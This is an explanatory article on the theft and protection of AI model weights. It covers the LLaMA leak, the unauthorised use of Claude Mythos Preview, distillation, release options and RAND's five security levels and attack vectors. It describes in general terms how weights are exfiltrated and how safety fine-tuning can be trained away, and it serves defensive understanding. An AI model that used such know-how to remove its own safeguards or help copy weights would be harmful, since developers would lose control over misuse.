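# Theft and protection of AI model weights, and the choice between closed and open release

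## What model weights are and what changes when someone copies them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produces. They encode what the model can do, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge. Some developers therefore keep a model closed, which means that they keep its weights private and let others use it only through a service they control. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The choice matters more as models become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

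### From training to a file of numbers

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on. With three inputs, the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is another learned number, called a bias, which people usually count among the weights. The network's architecture is its plan (how many layers it has and which units feed which). Engineers choose the architecture before training begins, when the weights are still more or less random.

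Training makes the weights useful. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software measures the prediction error, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced it, and makes that small change. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode knowledge of grammar, chemistry and programming, though rarely in a form that anyone can read directly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

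After the initial training, developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images for a model that hospitals will use. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can train it away.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights stay fixed while the computer runs the user's input through all those sums and produces an answer, token by token. Most people use models only remotely. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers do the inference and send back the answer. The weights stay in the data centre. Users also don't deal with the bare model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines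 several models with a chat interface and other software, and many services check inputs and outputs with filters, which are separate programs and not part of the weights.

### The size of the file

The size of a weights file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. One trillion weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1 terabyte at 8 bits each. Developers can round the weights so that they take fewer bits, which saves memory and often lowers quality only slightly.

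Two models show how much space the rounding saves. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Our World in Data puts its size on disk at roughly 700 gigabytes, which works out at 32 bits per weight. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight release as of late July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3 but takes up only a little over twice the space. At exactly 4 bits per weight it would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the download is about 1.56 terabytes, probably because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model keep a higher precision.

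A file of that size fits on a portable hard drive, but it is far larger than most industrial secrets. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because terabytes leaving a building or a network are easier to notice than a page of design notes.

### What a thief needs and what a thief gains

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights file also needs computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture. The architecture is the easier of the two to obtain, and RAND considers it harder to secure than the weights themselves. It is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers need for their daily work, so one of them could memorize it, and an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights.

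The computing power to run a model costs money, but little compared with training. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The hardware must also have enough memory to hold the model. In July 2026 a user ran Kimi K3 on two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, according to a deployment report the user posted on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The weights filled about 103 of the 141 gigabytes of memory on every chip. The model was ready 13 minutes after a cold start. It produced 16.8 tokens (about 12 words) a second for a single request and about 147 tokens a second across 54 simultaneous requests.

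Few hobbyists own sixteen such chips, but a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state can rent them. The K3 user also had the advantage of a published architecture and ready-made software, and even so one of the two packages failed on this hardware because of a memory bug. Someone with a closed model's stolen weights would have to write or adapt that software without the developer's help, which would take skilled engineers and some time.

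But the thief does not have to pay to develop the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Poleg calculates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of this kind of spending. The weights embody the results of all this research, so the thief benefits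 from the failed experiments too.

Spending has since grown far larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although that sum covers all uses, including serving customers.

The weights file contains no training data, no training code and no record of which experiments failed. A thief can run the model and fine-tune it, but has to work out separately how to build its successor.

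### Why a copy escapes control

A developer that hosts its own model can limit misuse by tracking what users do, capping how many requests they send, and revoking their access (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). These controls work because every request passes through the developer's computers. Requests to a copy on someone else's machines do not, so the developer can't log them, filter the inputs and outputs, or cut off the user. The copy keeps the refusals the model was trained to give, but the new holder can remove them by fine-tuning.

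Corrections also don't reach the copy. When a developer discovers a trick that gets past its safeguards, it can change the hosted model for every user at once. If it has published the model's weights, it can only offer a new version and hope that people switch, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A thief who benefits from the flaw has reason to keep it, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers towards caution.

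Hosted models are still vulnerable. Solaiman notes that attackers can get around a system's safeguards even when they can only send it queries. But the provider can notice such an attack and respond.

### Four events that people often confuse

Theft of weights means moving the file out of a protected system without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. The thief ends up with the complete model and can keep it for good. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible if leaks are counted separately from theft, since Meta's LLaMA spread in 2023 after Meta had given the weights to outside researchers.

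Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights. An intruder with a stolen password or a borrowed account can use the model, perhaps to serious effect, but has no copy of the weights. Once the developer notices and cuts off access, the intruder keeps only the answers already received.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities through its outputs. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but rivals can do it without consent. Denain and Wu mention, for example, that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The copier never accesses the weights and must supply its own base model and computing power. The result is a different model with some of the same abilities. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation,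 because the copier uses the answers that the developer sells.

Publishing a model's weights, like stealing them, puts copies in the hands of strangers. But a developer that plans to publish can test the model beforehand without its safeguards, or remove dangerous material from the training data. A developer that expects to keep its model closed has less reason to do either, so a stolen model may well be more dangerous than a published one of equal ability. Publication also makes the weights available to everyone, including researchers who look for flaws, whereas a theft gives them only to the thief, and the public may never hear of it.

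### The range of release

Several arrangements lie between a secret model and a free download. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven options. The examples in the table below are theirs, except for the last, which comes from Solaiman.

| Option | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
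| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's computers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Study and rebuild the model within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Do all of this without limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

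The models in the first four rows are closed in the sense that matters for security, which is that the developer keeps the weights. Claude Mythos is a more recent example. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) reported in April 2026 that it was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for public release.

Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The term "open source", which people often apply to every downloadable model, therefore overstates how open most of them are. Many developers also attach a licence that forbids certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms stop anyone who intends to break them, and cite allegations that Meta's models were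 used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

Developers can also make a model more open in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied the risks between releases. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Approving each downloader individually is no more secure, because the developer cannot see whether an approved researcher forwards the file.

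Running a downloaded model takes hardware and skill. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) argues that people who lack either may be unable to use an open-weight model in practice, while a closed model with a simple chat window can reach millions, including bad actors. Publishing weights therefore widens access most for those who already have chips and engineers.

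A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but the releases in the lower rows of the table cannot be reversed. Özcan and colleagues describe them as having "no undo button". Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. RAND therefore concludes that guarding particular copies of a published model is pointless.

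That asymmetry favours caution, but waiting delays the benefits of open release. Open weights let a university or a small company study a model that it could not afford to train, and adapt it to uses such as a language that large developers neglect. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. Solaiman also raises the concern that closed release concentrates power in the few organisations that can build such systems.

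Any capable model raises two questions: how well its developer can protect the weights, and whether and when the developer should publish them. The decision to publish depends partly on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If weights of similar ability are already on the internet, even perfect protection prevents little misuse. The decision also depends on how well the developer can protect the weights. If a hostile state can steal them, keeping the model closed withholds it from researchers and defenders but not from the most dangerous adversary.

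## Two breaches compared, LLaMA in 2023 and Claude Mythos in 2026

In March 2023 an unknown person posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, on the public internet. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. Anthropic had kept that model from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Meta permanently lost control of its files, while no report suggests that anyone copied the weights of Mythos, although headlines called both events leaks.

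### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It had trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or beat much bigger models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study its models.

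Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) sets out the terms of access. The licence allowed only noncommercial use, mainly for research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could have the models. Approved applicants received the weights themselves, and only the licence stopped them from passing the files on. The files were small enough to share, since at 16 bits per weight the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes and all four together less than 250.

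On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another instead of relying on a central server, so a company can't stop the sharing by having one machine shut down. The same day, a user asked Meta on the project's GitHub page to add the torrent to the official download instructions.

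According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Nobody has publicly established who made the first copy. Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and the press coverage does not describe a break-in at the company. The most likely source is therefore someone Meta had approved, or someone who got a copy from an approved person.

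Meta responded mainly with copyright complaints, but the torrent stayed up. Hugging Face took down copies of the weights after Meta complained on 6 March, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned users against uploading more. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a repository with a script that downloaded LLaMA from another site. The notice alleged that most of the copies derived from that repository infringed too, so GitHub removed the original and all the derived copies, 403 repositories in total.

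Meta defended its approach, saying it balanced responsibility with openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, disagreed. He told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because the model remained fairly closed to the general public but was accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it. Researchers who respected the licence still had to apply for access and wait.

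### What people built, and the harm they feared

A week after the leak, the software developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary computer without a powerful graphics chip. Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks the smallest LLaMA model to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned the same model to create Alpaca, which came close to one of OpenAI's commercial models at a modest cost. They took Alpaca offline on 21 March, citing hosting costs and safety concerns.

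The leak didn't cause all of this. Universities could get LLaMA from Meta legitimately, so Stanford would probably have built Alpaca anyway. Llama.cpp contains no weights, and Gerganov could have written it without the leak, but far fewer hobbyists would have had a model to run with it.

Experts disagreed about the danger. A CyberScoop article said it was "eminently possible" to use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but that more specialised harmful uses would probably take a fair amount of technical skill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that nobody knew the full capabilities of such models, so each additional model in circulation raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous capability. Others thought wider access would improve safety, as Vincent reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote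 to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in June about the potential for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk beforehand and what it had done to prevent abuse.

These were mostly predictions. Press coverage from March 2023 describes experiments such as imitations of Star Trek characters, and does not link any fraud or attack to the leaked files. This is only mildly reassuring, because such harm would be hard to trace. A fraudulent email does not show which model wrote it, and Meta has no record of what people ask the copies to do.

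Meta's later decisions also make the leak's effects hard to isolate. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, a stronger successor, and let almost anyone download the weights and use them commercially. Anyone who misused a Llama model after that date could have got it from Meta. The allegations of Chinese military use, for example, date from 2024.

The apparently mild consequences of the LLaMA leak are a poor guide to what would happen if a current model leaked. LLaMA was roughly as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020. It also had no safeguards to remove, because Meta had not fine-tuned it to refuse requests.

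### The Mistral leak of January 2024

RAND wrote that at least one top model, "and arguably two", had leaked irreversibly. One of the two was LLaMA, and the other came from Mistral, a French developer. RAND cites a GamesBeat article of 31 January 2024, in which Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a new model that approached GPT-4 in performance. RAND does not explain "arguably", which may reflect doubt about whether a model that only approached GPT-4 was among the most capable of its time. Mistral also published the weights of other models, so it lost less secrecy through the leak than OpenAI or Anthropic would have lost through a similar one.

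### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 40 selected companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The model had already found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Glasswing as a way to manage misuse by restricting the model to secure partner and vendor environments.

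On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez relays Bloomberg's report that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group guessed where the model was located.

Bloomberg had good evidence that the group could use Mythos. It relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The evidence for what the group did with the model is weaker. The same person said the group had used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, and a demonstration can't prove that. Other outlets and the Californian bulletin repeated the story, but they all drew on Bloomberg, so they add little independent confirmation.

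Anthropic confirmed less than the headlines suggested. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor's environment. This was early in the investigation, and further work could have changed that assessment.

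David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen" because forty companies probably meant thousands of people with access, and each new partner added more. This argument is sound, since any one of those people could share a login. Lindner also argued that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, because the forum's success shows only that a capable intelligence service could probably have got in too.

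Anthropic could end the access by cancelling the login, closing the vendor's environment or taking the model offline. But it had to know about the intruders first, and they had used Mythos for two weeks before Bloomberg reported on them. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access.

### What each company could take back

Meta could not take LLaMA back from the people who had downloaded it, and they can still use and share it. The group that used Mythos never had a copy of the model, so it could use Mythos only while the login worked.

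Governments also keep some power over a hosted model, whereas no government order could have recalled LLaMA after its weights leaked. In June 2026, the US government ordered a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, withdrawn, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026).

Even so, cutting off access does not undo all the harm, because an intruder who used a model like Mythos to find a flaw in widely used software would still know about the flaw. The damage depends on how quickly someone patches it. Intruders can also use the model's answers for distillation, although a handful of people would struggle to collect enough. The three Chinese companies that copied abilities from Claude generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

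Neither breach led to a known catastrophe, probably because only LLaMA's weights spread publicly, and it was the less capable model. If Mythos's weights had spread by torrent in April 2026, attackers everywhere could have used them to search for the flaws that Glasswing's partners were trying to fix, and Anthropic could not have stopped them.

In both cases the weak point seems to have been an outsider the company had chosen to trust. Meta trusted approved researchers with the files, and Anthropic trusted a contractor with access to a partner's systems. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A developer can't avoid that risk by keeping a model closed, because employees, contractors and partners still need to work with it. But it can limit what they are able to take, for example by letting contractors query the model without giving them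 access to weights they could post on 4chan.

### The public record of weight theft

As of early December 2026, no developer, court or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* had found no such case a year earlier, and the Mythos incident does not count as one.

The public cases closest to weight theft involve other secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A judge later overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show an intent to benefit China, but the trade-secret convictions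 stand, according to the OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026). The documents described the hardware and software platforms on which Google runs its AI, which would help a rival build a model but could not be run as one.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former researcher for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok models to OpenAI. xAI said the researcher had admitted the theft in writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The complaint gives only xAI's account and does not confirm that any weights were stolen.

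Distillation of closed models, by contrast, is well documented. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This suggests that the companies did not have the weights, since they probably would not have worked so hard to imitate models they already held. It does not rule out theft by an intelligence service, which might not share a stolen model with commercial companies.

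The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because the most capable thieves are the least likely to be found out. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years, so counting only the detected ones underestimates the threat. Theft is also harder to notice when copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet.

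The absence of a publicly known theft is strong evidence that none has happened only if most thefts become public. Let q be the probability that a theft has happened, estimated before looking at the public record, and let p be the probability that a theft would have become public by now. If the record shows no theft, the probability that one has happened falls from q to q(1 − p) / (1 − qp). Suppose that q is 20%. If nine in ten thefts become public, the estimate falls to about 2%. If only one in ten does, it falls to about 18%. These inputs are only illustrations, since nobody has good figures for either.

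The value of p depends on the thief. Activists and pranksters tend to publish what they take, as with LLaMA, and criminals may try to sell it or demand a ransom. The silence is therefore fairly good evidence that such people have not obtained a leading closed model. A state that wants to use a model in secret has good reason to hide the theft, so the silence is much weaker evidence about attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

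The evidence from RAND's interviews is also limited. Only six of the 32 interviewees were government national security personnel, and outsiders can't check what they said about secret operations. Their remark was about state attacks in general, so it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model. Even so, it means that a developer can't treat the absence of publicly known breaches as proof that its defences would stop a state.

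## The RAND report of 2024 and its five security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, divides attackers into five grades and describes a matching security level for each. Several AI companies had already promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND found no concrete plans for it in their policies and offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

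### How RAND collected its evidence

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more used to work at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, but these groups add up to 32. The researchers also read academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage.

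The researchers compiled a list of attack vectors from these sources, which are distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for secret cases of its use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. They saw the draft scores, suggested corrections and discussed the scores with one another at workshops.

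The scores are less precise than they look. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score may have drawn no objection because experts agreed with it, or because few of them knew enough to object. The company employees knew what was practical in an AI laboratory, but they had a stake in RAND's recommendations.

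### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the skill, money, staff, time and existing access behind an operation.

| Grade | Kind of operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups pursuing a minor target |
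| OC3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 of these a year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that matter most to a leading state |

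The grades describe operations, so one organisation can run operations of different grades. A criminal group that makes opportunistic attacks on hundreds of companies is running an OC2 operation, but if it concentrates on one of them, the operation is OC3. A leading state's routine spying counts as OC4. An OC5 operation could involve about 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, as well as legal cover, intercepted communications and infrastructure that the state has built up over decades.

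Each grade includes the abilities of those below it. OC3 is the oddest mixture because it combines crime syndicates with employees, and a disgruntled employee may know nothing about hacking. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

Security specialists often rate a defence by what it would cost to break, for instance $500,000 for a usable flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND considers this misleading when the attacker is a state. A state that has already built or bought its tools can reuse them at little extra cost, and may do so often. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND.

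### Thirty-eight ways towards the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The table gives one well-known case for each category. None of these cases involved the theft of a leading model's weights, but they show that the methods have worked against real and often well-defended targets.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | A past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Makes a computer carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw | The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with outdated media software on an employee's own computer |
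| Compromising credentials | 4 | Steals or guesses passwords, or tricks people into revealing them | In 2021 criminals entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, with a single leaked password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks or deceives the system that decides who may log in | In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read US officials' email |
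| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a copy or an entrance that the defences do not cover | Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a badly configured sharing link, which outsiders found in 2023 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or copies a model through its answers | Three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude |
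| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated computers, or picks up their signals from outside | The Stuxnet program reached an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Enters a building, plants a device or seizes equipment | In 2008 an infected flash drive at a base in the Middle East let spies into US military networks |
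| Supply chain | 3 | Gets in through a supplier's product or staff | In 2020 Russian hackers hid code in updates from the software company SolarWinds |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants people | A Twitter manager took payments from Saudi Arabia for information about its critics' accounts |

The four vectors in the first category differ mainly in who already knows about the flaw. The easiest targets are systems whose owners have not installed an available fix. In the LastPass case, the software's maker had released the fix more than two years earlier. Zero-days are harder to get, because they are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND separates finding a single zero-day from having a ready supply, and says that capable attackers should be expected to have several at any time.

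Some attack vectors are inexpensive: RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the connected device. Other vectors, such as an armed break-in or a military takeover of the building, are far beyond what most corporate security teams plan for.

### From a score to a security measure

Each attack vector has a score from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each of five grades of attacker. The score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation can carry out the attack in the real world. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Getting into an employee's laptop that has no useful permissions does not count.

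RAND told the experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protection, equivalent to its lowest security level, SL1. If a vector consisted of defeating a particular defence, they were to assume that the victim had it. Each score reflects the attackers in that grade who are best at the method, and whether they would accept the cost and risk. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that the attack would probably work against a developer with much better security, and a low score does not mean that a company is safe if many groups try the attack.

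RAND uses the scores to help decide which security level a measure belongs in. A measure against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers (OC1 for level 1, up to OC5 for level 5) score above 1 for that vector.

In a side-channel attack, a spy learns secrets from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, power use or timing. If this vector scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4, the rule would call for a first countermeasure at SL4. That is the level at which RAND's lists first include protecting the weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked emissions. At SL5, RAND adds stronger measures such as artificial noise and deliberate delays. The model must also take a constant time to answer, so that an observer learns nothing from its speed.

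In addition to applying the rule, RAND's researchers considered how the measures interact and where a company needs a backup in case one fails, and they adjusted the lists after further talks with the experts. Side-channel attacks were among the vectors on which the experts disagreed most, so their place at SL4 depends on a contested judgement.

Eight of the 38 attack vectors score 1 for all attackers up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A company that worries only about criminals and its own staff could reasonably ignore those eight, but it would remain exposed to attack by a state.

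The rule also treats every score above 1 alike. If amateurs have a slim chance with one method and an excellent chance with another, the rule requires a measure against each at SL1. RAND deals with this partly by making measures stricter from level to level. For example, a company must update its software moderately often at SL1 and very often at SL3.

### What each level adds

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark of security measures that experts consider the minimum needed to stop the matching grade of attacker. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. The benchmarks cover weights during training, research, internal use and public deployment, and weights that customers run on their own premises.

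SL1 should stop amateurs. At this level, a company requires proof of identity beyond a password, gives employees only the access they need, logs who uses sensitive files and has a basic ability to respond to incidents. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

At SL2 the company keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit and tracks the copies on its network. Guards control access to the data centres, and employees use physical security keys for sensitive work. Outside specialists review the defences, and the company rewards outsiders who report flaws. Most of this is established good practice, and the hard part is applying it everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

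SL3 is meant to protect against insiders and crime syndicates. Its main aim is to reduce the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that for a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Authorised employees work with the weights only through a restricted program that makes copying harder. The company strictly controls who may use this program, for instance by requiring more than one person's approval. It also uses software to detect unusual activity and decoys to help expose intruders, and it gives an elite outside team access to its designs and code and asks the team to try to break in.

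SL4 should stop most routine operations by states. At this level the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. It isolates the weights, limits how fast data can leave the system, and uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted outside a protected area of the chip. Nobody may bring other electronic devices near the machines. The company occasionally tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors and regularly tries to steal its own weights. Its security team must know how intelligence agencies work and be able to find zero-days itself.

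At SL5 the company keeps the weights, except for the copies that serve users, on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier, and engineers prove mathematically that the key hardware components behave as designed. The company provides personal protection for executives and for employees who handle sensitive material. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. If an urgent fault stops the isolated system, engineers must not connect an outside device to find the cause.

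The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND wants so many because a state may have a large stock of zero-days and other tools that are years ahead of public knowledge. If an attacker has probability p of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the probability of getting through all n is pⁿ. With p at 50%, that is 25% for two layers, about 6% for four and 0.4% for eight.

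Real layers are rarely that independent. If they run on the same operating system or the same few people administer them, a single zero-day or bribe may get an attacker through several at once. Layers also protect only the route they are placed on, so all eight would do nothing for a spare copy of the weights left on a less secure server. RAND warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

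### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". It said that standard products and practices could not protect a system connected to the internet from a capable and determined state. RAND left out measures that would need new scientific discoveries or might turn out to be impossible, but companies or their suppliers would still have to develop several of the measures it listed.

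The copies that serve customers are the hardest to protect, because a model that answers millions of people can't stay on an isolated network. RAND recommended developing a device that holds the weights and allows only a few simple operations on them, similar to the tamper-resistant modules that banks and other companies already use for their encryption keys. It also thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies and some of the work could take years. A draft standard for SL5 followed in 2026.

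RAND defines each of the first four levels as a system that can "likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop. It defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker. At the other, some said that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation.

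Past breaches cast doubt on the view that SL3 is enough. RAND points out that attackers have penetrated US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. But these cases do not prove that defence is hopeless, because failed attacks seldom make the news. Strong defences can be worth having when a state could eventually defeat them. Even the most capable states run few operations at the OC5 level, so a company makes theft less likely if stealing its weights would require one.

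The experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its model unless it cuts the number drastically, perhaps to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being bribed, blackmailed or tricked, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is about 2% with 20 people and 63% with 1,000.

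This dispute depends largely on what "access" means. RAND argues that narrow interfaces, which let people work with the model but not copy it, can remove much of the conflict between security and productivity. The company would still have to trust whoever builds and maintains the interface.

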